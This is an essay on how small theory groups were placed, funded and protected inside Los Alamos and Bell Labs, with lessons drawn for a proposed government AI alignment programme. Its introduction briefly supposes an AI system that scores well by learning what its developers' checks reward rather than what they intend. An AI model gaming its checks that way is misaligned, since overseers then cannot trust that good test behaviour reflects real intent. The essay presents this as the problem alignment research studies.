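# Small theory groups inside large scientific and military programmes, and what a government alignment programme could copy from them

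## What a protected theory group is and why a large programme would want one

A theory group is a small team that produces concepts, definitions, proofs and calculations rather than equipment or experiments. Several of the largest scientific and military organisations of the twentieth century had one. At the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, for example, theorists calculated how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, while chemists purified the metal and engineers built the parts around it. A theory group's host programme is the larger organisation that pays for the group and expects to use its results.

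Theorists in such a place have two kinds of work, which compete for the same hours. Service work is supplying calculations or advice when other parts of the host programme ask for them, such as working out how large an explosion an engineer's design will produce. Conceptual work is deciding what the problem is, which definitions to use, and which theorems or experiments would matter. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs was doing conceptual work in the 1940s when he decided to measure the information in a message by how improbable the message was, ignoring what it meant. Conceptual work often lacks the deadline and customer that service work usually has. Protection is any rule, contract or habit that keeps the host's urgent tasks from taking up all the theorists' time.

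AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when no one can check them. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it until its outputs score well. A system may score well because it does what they want or because it has learned what their checks reward, and the two can look alike on tasks too long or difficult for anyone to check. Much research on this problem is experimental, but some is conceptual, such as work on what "intend" should mean when instructions conflict, or on what would count as evidence that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. Several writers have proposed that a government run an alignment programme with a budget and staff on the scale of a national project. Its founders would have to decide what to do with its theorists.

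Most of the relevant experience comes from four places:

- The wartime Theoretical Division at Los Alamos (1943–1945) was part of the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb, which the US Army paid for through a contract with the University of California. The division's leader, the physicist Hans Bethe, in *Becoming director of the Los Alamos Theoretical Division*, remembered 20 or 30 members at the beginning and about a hundred at the end.
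- The research departments of Bell Labs worked inside the engineering arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system. AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, owned and paid for the laboratories from 1925 until the break-up of the company in 1984.
- The mathematics division of RAND belonged to a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that began as a military project at the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. The US Air Force was its main sponsor during the division's best-known years, from the late 1940s through the 1950s.
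- The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, had no host programme: Louis Bamberger, who had made his money in department stores, and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld endowed it in 1930, and its first professors started work in 1933. It matters here because military programmes hired some of its members as retained consultants, meaning theorists who keep a post elsewhere and take pay for part-time advice.

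### Why more people may not make the work faster

A programme with a large budget and a deadline will tend to hire more people. The standard account of why this can fail comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1974) drew on his time managing the development of a large operating system at IBM. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task among themselves and do not need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Conceptual work is far from meeting those conditions.

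The steps in theoretical work depend on one another. Researchers must define a quantity before they can prove a theorem about it, and a failed proof often sends them back to the definition. *A note about differential technological development*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this dependence in a toy model of alignment research. Suppose the whole job takes 1,000 person-years. Of that work, 900 person-years divide into five-year pieces that can all run at once, and the other 100 form four parts that each take 25 consecutive years. A programme could put 180 people on the divisible pieces and finish them in year five, but the full answer would still arrive in year 25. Doubling the staff would not bring that date forward. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows what share of alignment work is really sequential.

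A commenter on the post objected that its examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that many engineers can work in parallel once somebody has found a framework for what to build. Bethe remembered Los Alamos similarly, saying that "everything started with theory." If the reply is right, the host programme's large staff becomes useful only partway through, and how soon depends on the theorists.

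Another reason is that few people can do the work. Melvin Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, compared two people working for a year with a hundred people working for a week, which is about the same amount of labour (104 person-weeks against 100). He thought that the two, if well chosen, would produce the better design. He appealed to experience and gave no data, and this is probably the least documented part of the case against hiring. Still, people who think about an alignment programme tend to agree with him. Chris van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, doubted that even 40 motivated and well-funded top AI scientists could solve the problem in a few years, because he thought conceptual progress was hard to divide among people.

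The remaining reason is that somebody has to keep each added person informed. Brooks gives an example in which three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two person-months of work get done, which leaves seven for five people to do in the last month before the deadline. Some finished work is also wasted, because the team has to divide the job again. Brooks reckons the project ends up as late as if the manager had added nobody.

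The work of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, but the number of possible contacts between people grows faster. Each of n people can pair with n − 1 others, and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair needs half an hour a week together.

| People in the group | Pairs | Colleagues each person must keep up with | Hours per person per week |
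|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 49.5 |

In a group of eight, each person can find out what all the others are thinking in a morning. In a group of thirty, this would take each person more than a third of a 40-hour week, and in a group of a hundred it would leave no time to think.

Brooks meant the formula for tasks in which every part must be coordinated separately with every other part, but most pairs of people in a large organisation have little to discuss. Meetings of three or more, which the formula doesn't count, add to the load. More importantly, managers divide people into subgroups, which the formula also leaves out. Bethe recalled that when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had some 20 groups reporting directly to him, two advisers told him that this was impossible. They recommended divisions of five to ten groups,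 with five to ten scientists in each group. If a hundred people work in ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 45 pairs within each group and 45 among the leaders. The total is 495, a tenth of the number without groups. Dividing thirty people into five groups of six in the same way reduces the number of pairs from 435 to 85.

So the arithmetic by itself doesn't show that a theory group must be small. That depends on whether the work can be divided. Conway pointed out that every time a leader delegates part of a design and narrows somebody's scope, the range of designs the organisation can pursue also narrows, because some of the necessary conversations no longer take place. That loss is acceptable when the leader already knows roughly what the parts are, but in conceptual work, finding the parts is much of the job. If the head of an alignment programme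 sets up separate teams on honesty, oversight and stability of goals in the first week, and the right idea cuts across all three, no team has the task of finding it.

Some evidence suggests that contact slows work. Brooks cites Joel Aron of IBM, who studied nine large software systems and found about 10,000 instructions per person-year where programmers and system parts interacted very little, 5,000 where they interacted somewhat, and 1,500 where they interacted a great deal. But systems with many interactions are also harder to write. Discussing similar figures from Bell Labs, Brooks said he could not tell whether complex programs had needed more people or whether more people had slowed them down. These figures also come from programming, and statistical studies of team size in science bear more directly on theorists.

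The best argument for hiring more theorists anyway is that nobody knows in advance which idea will work. Suppose each theorist follows a separate idea, and each idea has the same chance of succeeding in any given year. If one theorist would wait 30 years on average for a success, ten would wait three years on average for the first one. The argument's weak point is that it assumes the chance stays constant, which means somebody 20 years into a line of work is no closer to the end than a beginner. If every idea needs ten years of groundwork, even a hundred theorists can't succeed in nine. On this view, extra theorists are worth having when the uncertainty is about which direction to take, and a founder should probably set up several small groups that don't need to agree, instead of one large one.

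### Why the group needs protection, and how protection can go wrong

A large programme can easily absorb a small theory group into its applied work. Vannevar Bush argued in *Science the Endless Frontier* (1945), the report that made the case for government support of basic research in the United States after the war, that research stops being basic when its sponsor expects immediate results from short-term support. Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, describes Bush as endorsing a kind of Gresham's law, in which applied research drives out pure research wherever an organisation mixes the two, as bad money drives out good. This could happen because engineers always have more questions, and a theorist who answers one has helped someone and has something to show for the week, whereas a week spent on a definition may produce nothing to show.

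This is probably not a law. In a foreword to the 2020 reissue of the Bush report, France Córdova, then director of the US National Science Foundation, observed that many university researchers now work across the whole range from fundamental discovery to application and see no division between them. But the founder of a theory group needs only the weaker claim that urgent requests will take whatever time nobody has reserved.

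Leaving theorists entirely alone, the obvious remedy, also has a bad reputation. *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985) gives the physicist Richard Feynman's view of the Institute for Advanced Study when he was at Princeton in the 1940s. Its members had no classes or other obligations. He thought that when ideas failed to come, they had nothing else to do and felt guilty, and still no ideas came. He blamed the lack of questions from students and of contact with experimenters.

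This is one outsider's impression, and his own career complicates it. A few years later, at Cornell University, he started working out the motion of a wobbling plate that someone had thrown in the cafeteria. He did it for fun and the problem had no importance, but by his account it led him back to the work that won him the Nobel Prize. He was completely free to choose his problems, but he also had students, and colleagues such as Bethe nearby. A founder can protect a group from urgent tasks without isolating it from other people.

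John von Neumann, a professor at the Institute who also advised Los Alamos, warned in *The Mathematician* (1947) that a mathematical subject that has moved far from its source in experience risks breaking up into a mass of insignificant branches. His reason was that mathematicians are free to choose their problems and judge success largely by elegance, whereas theoretical physicists get most of their problems from experiments and have to resolve any contradiction with them. He made exceptions for subjects whose related fields still have closer ties to experience, and for subjects influenced by people with exceptionally good taste. Otherwise, the only cure he saw was new, more or less empirical ideas. For a theory group inside a programme, the host's experiments are the natural source of such ideas.

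### What a founder has to decide

Protecting theorists without cutting them off comes down to eight decisions.

- Place in the hierarchy: to whom the group's leader reports, and whether the heads of other divisions can give theorists orders.
- Money: whether the sponsor approves each project or gives block funding, meaning money for the group's work as a whole, and for how many years at a time. Bush listed stable, continuous funding among his five fundamentals for a new research agency.
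- Problem choice: whether the theorists, their leader or the sponsor decides what they work on, and how much service work they owe the host.
- Hiring: who picks the theorists, how many, and whether they join the staff or serve as retained consultants. The speed of growth matters as well. Brooks quotes an estimate by V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Labs that a large project can absorb about 30% more people a year, at which rate a group of eight needs five years to reach 30. It is a rule of thumb for software, and the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos grew much faster.
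- Access to information: how much of the host's secret work the theorists may see. Without access they may solve the wrong problem, and each person with access is one more possible leak.
- Contact with experimenters: whether theorists and experimenters share buildings and meetings, or whether results reach the theorists only as finished reports.
- Supporting staff: how many people the group has to compute, program and write up. They free the theorists' time, but somebody has to supervise them, and a group with a large computing staff attracts requests for computing.
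- Review: who judges the group, how often and by what standard. Bush wanted universities and institutes to control their own research while the funding agency answered to the President and Congress. A theory group inside a programme has its sponsor much closer, and may have to go through several reviews before it has a result.

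## Placing theorists in the chain of command: the Los Alamos Theoretical Division

The most direct way to place a theory group inside a host programme is to make it a division equal in rank to those that build and test things, as Los Alamos did in 1943. Its theorists had a leader on the laboratory's governing board, access to nearly all of the laboratory's information, and their own computing staff. They also had a deadline and a steady stream of requests from the rest of the laboratory.

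*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) is the official account of the laboratory. David Hawkins wrote the wartime volume in 1946, after working there as an administrator and running part of its security system, so he was describing arrangements he had helped to manage. His preface says that an official record has to leave out many "subjective factors". The volume is probably reliable on who led which group and when, and less reliable on how people felt about it.

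### The division and its leader

Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project for the army, had two chains of command at Los Alamos. A commanding officer ran the army post, and Oppenheimer, as scientific director, ran the laboratory. Groves and his scientific adviser, James Conant, at first planned to make the scientists army officers once work on the bomb itself began, which they expected no earlier than 1944. The difficulties they expected under civilian management did not appear, and they dropped the plan.

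The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher advised Oppenheimer that he could not direct some 20 separate groups. Both worked at the Radiation Laboratory, the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rabi was associate director. Bethe recalled that they suggested that laboratory's divisions as the model and recommended him to lead the theorists. Their argument was about Oppenheimer's attention, not about protecting theory, but the theorists got a leader as a result who understood their work and had time to direct it.

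The laboratory began with four divisions: theoretical physics, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance, which dealt with guns and explosives. Their leaders sat on the Governing Board with Oppenheimer and a few senior administrators. The board heard the latest calculations and measurements and used them to set requirements for the chemists and the ordnance engineers. Bethe, who led the theoretical division, was therefore present when the board turned theoretical results into instructions for other divisions, and he could find out early what they needed from theory.

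Bethe's seat on the board took up a good deal of his time. For the first eight months the board spent perhaps two-thirds of its meetings on housing, transport, salaries and other matters unrelated to physics. It considered a request for a single pickup truck, and in May 1943 it decided who should get the last six apartments. In the summer of 1944 Oppenheimer replaced the overburdened board with an administrative board and a technical board, and Bethe sat on both.

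Most of the Theoretical Division's theorists were free of administrative work, which may have been their most useful protection. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the division had little to do with the laboratory's problems with staffing, construction and transport, and it ran itself "rather unobtrusively". When the laboratory reorganised in August 1944 and created two new divisions, the Theoretical Division kept its structure, though several of its groups changed their work.

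Bethe also kept doing physics himself. In *Meeting and working with Richard Feynman at Los Alamos*, he recalled quickly noticing that Feynman, then in his mid-twenties, was far abler than the rest of an already very able division. The two worked together from the beginning, and Bethe soon made him a group leader. A leader who only managed the division might have taken longer to notice Feynman's ability.

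By March 1944 the division had five formal groups. It had eight by the end of the war:

| Group | Leader, March 1944 | Leader, August 1945 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Edward Teller | Rudolf Peierls | Implosion; until June 1944, also the hydrogen bomb |
| T-2 | Robert Serber | Robert Serber | Theory of neutron diffusion |
| T-3 | Victor Weisskopf | Victor Weisskopf | Efficiency of the bomb; analysis of experiments |
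| T-4 | Richard Feynman | Richard Feynman | Problems in neutron diffusion |
| T-5 | Donald Flanders | Donald Flanders | Hand computing |
| T-6 | – | Eldred Nelson | Punched-card computing |
| T-7 | – | Joseph Hirschfelder | Damage from the explosion |
| T-8 | – | George Placzek | Possible future bombs |

Implosion, a method of setting off a plutonium bomb, became the laboratory's main problem in 1944. The boundaries between the groups were loose, and every group worked at some point on neutron diffusion, the spread of neutrons through a material.

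The division took a little over two years to grow to about a hundred members. Under Vyssotsky's rule of thumb of 30% growth a year, an initial 30 people would have become about 55 in that time. Some of the growth was easier than these numbers suggest, because the new people already knew the work. Nelson and Stanley Frankel, the first leaders of T-6, had worked on the bomb since 1942, and T-7 transferred as a group from the ordnance division. The hundred presumably also included the computing staff, so there were fewer theorists than that. The eight groups averaged 12 or 13 people, slightly more than Bacher and Rabi had recommended.

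The rest of the laboratory grew much faster. Oppenheimer and two colleagues had planned for a scientific staff of about a hundred, and 20 or 30 theorists would have been a large part of that. In May 1945 the laboratory had 2,231 people, nearly half of them soldiers with technical assignments, and the Theoretical Division made up between 4% and 5% of the total. The laboratory expanded mostly by adding engineers, explosives workers and technicians, without trying to keep the number of theorists in proportion.

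### Open inside, closed outside

The army normally protected secrets by dividing the work into compartments and telling each person only what his own task required. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit had met this system in other war research and strongly opposed it. They reasoned that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems together, and that nobody could foresee many of those problems until the work was well under way. If so, nobody could sensibly divide the work in advance.

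The army agreed to let scientists exchange information freely inside the laboratory in return for harsher restrictions around it. This strengthened the case for an isolated site. Los Alamos stood on a mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe, with one fence around the army post and another around the laboratory. Groves and Conant made Oppenheimer, rather than the commanding officer, responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, with an intelligence officer to advise him. Hawkins and colleagues describe this arrangement as a guarantee against military control of what scientists could tell one another. The arrangement also gave the scientists a reason to be careful, because a serious leak might have led the army to impose stricter rules.

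Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work. A regular listener would have had a fairly complete picture of its problems and progress. Hawkins and colleagues concede that, among the laboratory's channels of communication, the colloquium was the hardest to justify on narrow technical grounds and seemed the most dangerous to security, but they defend it because it gave people a sense of common effort. Speakers could usually avoid topics of great military value but little scientific value, and they sometimes left out the numbers.

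The laboratory's document room followed a similar policy. Its staff were not to withhold information from anyone who could work more effectively with it, or who would be better able to keep secrets from outsiders if he knew more. This was looser than the army's usual test, which required a reader to need a document for his assigned task. But the staff still worked from a list of people entitled to see all or some categories of secret reports, which group and division leaders kept up to date. In January 1945 the room held 6,090 reports, and about a tenth of them circulated each week.

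This came with restrictions on the scientists' private lives. Until the autumn of 1944 they could not travel beyond a limited area or meet acquaintances from outside, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Army censors read their mail from December 1943. Many of the staff had asked for official censorship because they suspected that somebody was already secretly opening their letters.

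Isolation also did some damage to the work, because Los Alamos depended on other sites in the bomb project. Under rules of June 1943, only named representatives could exchange information with the project's laboratory in Chicago, and only on certain topics, so a theorist who knew nearly everything the laboratory at Los Alamos knew could still miss something that people in Chicago could have told him. Estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive were so vague and contradictory that the Governing Board called sensible scheduling impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November. An outside committee that Groves had appointed noted in May 1943 that Los Alamos had learned of one possible bomb material "somewhat by accident".

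The best example of the value of openness is a discovery that changed the laboratory's plans. Experimenters were measuring how uranium reacts with slow neutrons, because theorists needed the figures for a bomb material that the laboratory later set aside. The results, combined with a theoretical argument, gave reason to expect that plutonium from the production reactors would contain an isotope that could make the simpler of the two bomb mechanisms unusable. Samples confirmed this in the summer of 1944, and the August reorganisation followed. If the laboratory had strictly compartmentalised information, the people who understood what the measurements implied for plutonium might never have seen them. But there is no compartmentalised version of the laboratory to compare it with, so how much time openness saved is a matter of judgement.

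### One problem: how neutrons spread

In a chain reaction, neutrons split atomic nuclei, which releases more neutrons. The reaction sustains itself only if new neutrons appear at least as fast as others escape or are absorbed. The critical mass is the amount of material at which the two rates balance, and calculating it requires knowing how neutrons are distributed in the material. The laboratory needed good estimates of the critical mass long before it had enough material to measure it.

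The work began at Berkeley in 1942. According to *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a historian's chapter on the early calculations, Serber asked two young physicists, Nelson and Frankel, to improve on the diffusion theory in a set of secret British papers. They wrote down an exact equation for the problem and found an exact solution for flow in one direction in the existing literature.

The equation balances the neutrons that enter or start in each small region against those that leave it or disappear there, taking into account their speeds and directions. It was fairly simple to write down, but nobody knew an exact solution to the full version. One approximation treated neutrons like heat spreading through a solid. This made the calculations easy, but it assumes that the number of neutrons changes little over the distance a neutron typically travels between collisions. The assumption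 fails badly in an object only about as large as that distance.

Nelson and Frankel's alternative was to solve the exact equation for a special case. Their solution held under four conditions:

- All neutrons move at the same speed.
- The nuclei they hit stay still, and the collisions take no energy from the neutrons.
- Neutrons scatter equally in all directions.
- The average distance between collisions is the same in the nuclear material and in whatever surrounds it.

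For more than a year, much of the division's work went into finding solutions that needed fewer of these conditions. Removing the last condition took many attempts. The theorists' first method gave a useful check on the older results but became extremely laborious when the two distances differed. In June 1944 they brought in an easier technique from a laboratory in Montreal, and by August they could do without the condition, although some cases still took a lot of calculation.

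The theorists kept the third condition, equal scattering, even though it was untrue. In test cases it still gave very accurate results, provided that they replaced the real scattering rate with a suitable average. They judged the second condition reasonable except for certain surrounding materials. Feynman's group mainly dealt with the remaining condition, a single neutron speed, by breaking a problem with many speeds into a series of problems with one speed each. Its first solutions applied only to unrealistic cases, such as a block of infinite size. By July 1944 the group could treat a sphere surrounded by another material. Soon afterwards it could include collisions that took energy from the neutrons, but only by limiting the problem to three or four different speeds.

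Serber's and Feynman's groups could work at the same time because everyone agreed on the full equation. The conceptual work on neutron diffusion was largely finished before Bethe's division existed. Each condition defined a piece of the problem, and progress on one piece remained useful whatever happened to the others. Conway's warning about delegating too early matters much less once a governing equation exists, but alignment theorists do not have one yet.

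The theorists could also check their calculations against experiments. The laboratory built a small test reactor, the Water Boiler, which ran on uranium dissolved in water. Members of the division calculated its critical mass by several methods, mainly to see how far the methods disagreed. When the reactor first sustained a chain reaction, in May 1944, the predicted value was almost exactly right. The theorists' prestige in the laboratory rose, even though they said the accuracy was luck because they had needed to guess some of the inputs. Later measurements changed some of the figures they had used.

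The theorists' predictions were less accurate for a series of test assemblies made with a compound of uranium and hydrogen, where they were off by about 50% on the critical size. Better measurements of the neutrons' energies reduced the gap considerably. The theorists concluded that the rest came from errors in the experimental data, not in the theory, but they were not certain. The metal assemblies that mattered for the bombs were easier to calculate, and the predictions for them agreed closely with experiment.

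The most public check on the division's work was the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. In June the division had predicted a yield equal to between 5,000 and 13,000 tons of TNT, leaving out one effect that it could not calculate reliably. The official figure was 17,000. When the theorists put a measurement from the test into the calculation and dropped some pessimistic assumptions, they also got about 17,000. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this agreement "conceals several unsolved problems", but the theory was good enough for the decisions the laboratory had to make.

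### The computing groups

Even the approximate methods required a lot of arithmetic. At the Governing Board's first meeting, in March 1943, somebody reported "with some triumph" that the laboratory had borrowed one calculating machine from Berkeley. Flanders's group of human computers did the arithmetic for the division's other groups and also studied the mathematics of computation. Hawkins and colleagues say that the division could not have done its work without the group, and admit that they gave it very little space in their account.

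The division then turned to IBM's punched-card machines, which business offices used for accounting. According to *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, the scientists did this without a directive from the army organisation above them. They ordered the machines for calculating critical masses of awkward shapes, but by the time the machines arrived in April 1944, implosion had become the more urgent problem. The theorists had spent considerable effort on a simplified model of implosion that people could work through by hand, and they found its results very hard to interpret. They used the machines to solve more realistic equations instead, and the first results were so satisfactory that they dropped the simplified model.

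Bethe recalled in 1996 that Feynman and a colleague assembled the half-dozen or so machines themselves, using a tool kit and printed instructions. An IBM expert the army had drafted arrived about ten days later and told them he had never seen untrained people do this. Bethe also said that Feynman became the leader of the machine group. But Hawkins and colleagues name Frankel and Nelson as its leaders when it became a separate group in September 1944, and list Feynman under neutron diffusion. Their earlier record is probably more reliable about titles, though Feynman may well have directed the machine work for a time without holding the post.

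Both computing groups belonged to the Theoretical Division, so the people who understood the calculations could decide which ones came first. They could also reuse machines bought for one problem on another without negotiating with a separate computing department. The division did not have to persuade the engineers, who had urgent calculations of their own, to accept its priorities.

### Teller's separate group

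Teller wanted to develop a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, but the theoretical work on it did not fit the wartime deadline. The Super would release energy by joining light nuclei and would need an atomic bomb to ignite it. When Oppenheimer gathered leading theorists at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, they decided within two days that they had nearly solved the theory of the atomic bomb, and turned eagerly to Teller's idea. By the end of the conference they had concluded that the atomic bomb would take a major effort and had to come first.

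Los Alamos put the Super on its programme at low priority, and Groves's outside committee agreed in May 1943. Systematic theoretical work on it began only that autumn, after Teller had asked for more. Even then, nobody reserved time for it, and Teller and his group worked mostly on more urgent problems.

The Governing Board reviewed the Super in February 1944. The weapon would clearly take much longer to develop than the board had thought, but it decided to continue wherever the work did not interfere with the main programme. Richard Tolman, who attended as Groves's adviser, said that the laboratory had a long-range obligation to pursue the Super even if the war did not require it. Teller did not yet have time set aside for this work. In March his group, T-1, was responsible for both implosion and the Super.

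In June 1944 Teller and his group left the division and began reporting directly to Oppenheimer. The official explanation was that their work was exploratory, whereas the division's main duty was to supply data for designing atomic bombs. In September the group became the theoretical branch of a new division, led by the physicist Enrico Fermi, that was meant to investigate promising ideas outside the main programme. Fermi's division also had experimenters, some of whom measured quantities needed for the Super calculations.

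The Theoretical Division lost the leader of its implosion group, T-1, just as implosion was becoming the only practical way to use plutonium. The laboratory had an unusually good replacement in Peierls, who had worked on the theory of the bomb in Britain and had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. Frankel also left the punched-card group for Fermi's division in January 1945. Hawkins and colleagues do not report any delay from these departures. Without capable replacements, the same decision could have done much more harm.

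The separation preserved a small group that worked mainly on the Super, which would take too long to develop to help the war effort. It also kept Teller at the laboratory, where he sat on the new technical board and advised the whole bomb project on the danger of accidental chain reactions in the uranium plants. His group also did some service work, making safety calculations for one of those plants and re-examining other ways of setting off a bomb when implosion looked doubtful in the winter of 1944–45. Work on the Super was most intense in the spring of 1945 and continued for several months after the war.

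The laboratory judged from this work that the Super was feasible, "in a convincing but not decisive way". This was too optimistic. New calculations in 1950 indicated that the design the laboratory had studied would probably not ignite, and the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1952 depended on a different idea, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had proposed in 1951. The separate group had kept research on the Super going, but it had also worked for more than a year on an answer that turned out to be wrong. It had no early, fairly cheap experiment, like the Water Boiler, that could have tested its calculation as a whole.

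### How much protection the other theorists had

The theorists were hired for urgent tasks and had very little time for anything else. The production plants' schedules gave the laboratory about two years before it would have enough uranium and plutonium for a bomb, and after that every month of delay counted as a loss to the war. Bethe felt that people were constantly urging him to work harder. The division worked eight hours a day, six days a week, and still had far more work than it could do.

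Much of the division's work was helping experimenters. Every experimental group had assigned theorists, who calculated before an experiment whether it would be accurate enough to be worth doing and afterwards helped interpret the results. When the laboratory turned to implosion in August 1944, Bethe's division drew up a formal plan assigning its groups to help particular experimental groups, and theorists attended those groups' meetings. Hawkins and colleagues write that the division was perhaps the most thoroughly organised of the laboratory's service divisions. Advising experimenters still took a considerable part of its time in the last year of the war, when its members also checked the plans for every part of the Trinity test.

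Service work helped theory by bringing a steady supply of new problems and measurements, which von Neumann later recommended as the cure for mathematics that has lost touch with experience. It also gave theorists some influence over the experiments. Feynman, for instance, proposed a safe way to study quantities of material that would otherwise have been dangerous to assemble. Nobody carried out his experiment as he described it, but several others used its principle.

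The laboratory also had an unusual reason to listen to its theorists. A full test would use up material that could have gone into a weapon, so the laboratory could run only one or two. Engineers had to test the parts of the bomb separately and rely on theory to predict how they would work together. A theorist's seat on the governing board is probably worth less in an organisation that can easily build and test the complete system.

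Still, constant urgency harmed the division's work despite its rank and access. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr first visited, in December 1943, production demands and many small problems had drawn the physicists away from some of the fundamental questions. They had neglected the process of fission itself, which made some important predictions unreliable. Bohr's interest led to new theoretical and experimental work that answered many of these questions. The neglected work was useful to the bomb as well as to physics, but it took an eminent visitor with no assigned tasks to get it started. A founder who copies Bethe's division would do well to give somebody inside it time to look for fundamental questions that the others have neglected.

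## Paying for theorists without approving each project: the research departments of Bell Labs

Unlike the wartime theorists at Los Alamos, researchers at Bell Labs had time to work on fundamental questions. A small charge on telephone service in most of the United States funded their work, and nobody outside the laboratories had to approve individual projects. The arrangement survived one antitrust suit, but a second ended it.

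### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

AT&T owned all or part of the local telephone companies in the Bell System, known as operating companies. According to a court filing by the Department of Justice, they served about 82% of the country's telephones at the end of 1973. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979), a ruling on how much research telephone customers should pay for, explains how the money reached Bell Labs:

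1. Customers paid their bills to an operating company. State regulators set its rates to cover reasonable costs and a return for investors.
2. The operating company paid AT&T a fee under a "licence contract", and AT&T promised it advice, services and continuous fundamental research. Just before October 1974 the fee was 1% of the company's revenues, after some adjustments. It had been higher in earlier decades.
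3. AT&T spent part of the fee on its own headquarters. With the rest it paid Bell Labs for research and "fundamental development", which meant exploring a technology before anyone had decided to make a product from it.
4. Bell Labs divided the work into "cases", each with a number, a title and a written authorisation. Some cases ran for a short fixed period and others for many years.

In the mid-1970s the fees paid for about 85 cases, at a total of about $218 million a year, or an average of $2.6 million each. Some had titles as broad as "Physics Research" and "Chemical Research". Authorising a case that broad was close to block funding, because it meant agreeing to keep a field going and left the choice of problems to people inside the laboratories.

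Development had a different paymaster. Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit*, a news report from February 1976, gives the laboratories' income for 1975:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Operating companies, directly | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |

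Western Electric paid for the design of specific products and recovered the cost when it sold them, mostly to the operating companies. Telephone customers therefore paid for most development as well, but through the price of equipment. Bruce Hannay, the vice-president for research, told Physics Today that charging basic research to products in the same way would have caused endless arguments about each product's share.

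AT&T's 34% covered much more than research, including planning the telephone network and setting quality standards. Noll, an engineer who worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s, writes in his history *Memories* (2015) that about 6% of the staff worked in the formal research area, or about 840 people in 1965. Research took about 12% of the budget, including some spent by departments outside that area. In the mid-1960s, it cost about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenues.

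The share of the licence fee that went to Bell Labs varied by year. Physics Today put it at about half and the California regulator's staff put it at about 40%, and both are probably right. In 1974 Pacific Telephone, the main operating company in California, paid AT&T $29.6 million, of which $16.8 million (57%) was for Bell Labs. That October, AT&T stopped charging a percentage of revenue and began charging its actual costs plus a return on its investment. Pacific's payment rose to $46.7 million in 1975, but the part for Bell Labs rose only to $19.2 million (41%).

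The rapid growth in these payments worried the California Public Utilities Commission, which had previously taken a standard percentage off the fee when it set telephone rates. Two of its accountants spent two years studying what the money bought, and the one who studied Bell Labs examined each research case. He argued that most of the work ended up in products, so Western Electric should pay for $154 million of the $218 million. Kenneth McKay of Bell Labs replied that the first transistor had been a laboratory experiment with no commercial use. The commission decided that neither side had proved its case, and allowed Pacific to charge its customers for half the cost of research.

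The commission had no power to stop Pacific from paying AT&T, so the immediate loss fell on shareholders rather than researchers. But AT&T owned about 90% of Pacific, and if every state had ruled the same way, AT&T would have had a strong reason to cut research. A fee fixed as a percentage of revenue had given outsiders less reason to ask what each piece of research was for.

### Kelly's rules for keeping research separate

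Mervin Kelly, a physicist, became director of research at Bell Labs in 1936 and its president in 1951. In a lecture that the Royal Society published in 1950, he explained the laboratories' organisation to British scientists and used them as his example of "an institute of creative technology". *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir by John Pierce (1975), quotes his views at length. Pierce had directed communication research at the laboratories and had seen Kelly's rules in practice.

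Kelly divided technical work into three areas. Research and fundamental development were "non-scheduled", because nobody could predict when a new idea would work. Systems engineers, about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff, studied what the telephone network needed and decided which new systems were worth developing. Engineers in specific development then built those systems to a plan and a timetable.

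The systems engineers gave researchers some protection by dealing with the operating companies and turning the companies' needs into technical requirements. When Bell Labs considered developing the Nike anti-aircraft missile for the army, a preliminary study found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar. Full development started only after researchers had filled that gap. Kelly had seen other military projects mix research with development to save time, and he thought this had slowed them down.

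He had several rules for research itself:

- Researchers should be as good as those who do distinguished work in universities, and have equivalent freedom.
- Basic research should form a single unit, or at most share one with closely related applied research.
- Only someone expert in research should set its programme, salaries and working conditions.
- Professional managers who are not scientists should run budgets, workshops and typing, so that research leaders can keep their attention on science.

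Kelly also thought about what happens after a success. When his researchers invented the transistor in 1947, people all over the telephone system saw uses for it, and the inventors might have spent years helping them. Bell Labs instead set up a separate group nearby to learn how to design transistors for particular jobs. Some researchers who preferred development joined it and brought their knowledge with them, while the others stayed in research. A theory group that produces a useful definition or proof would face similar requests for help.

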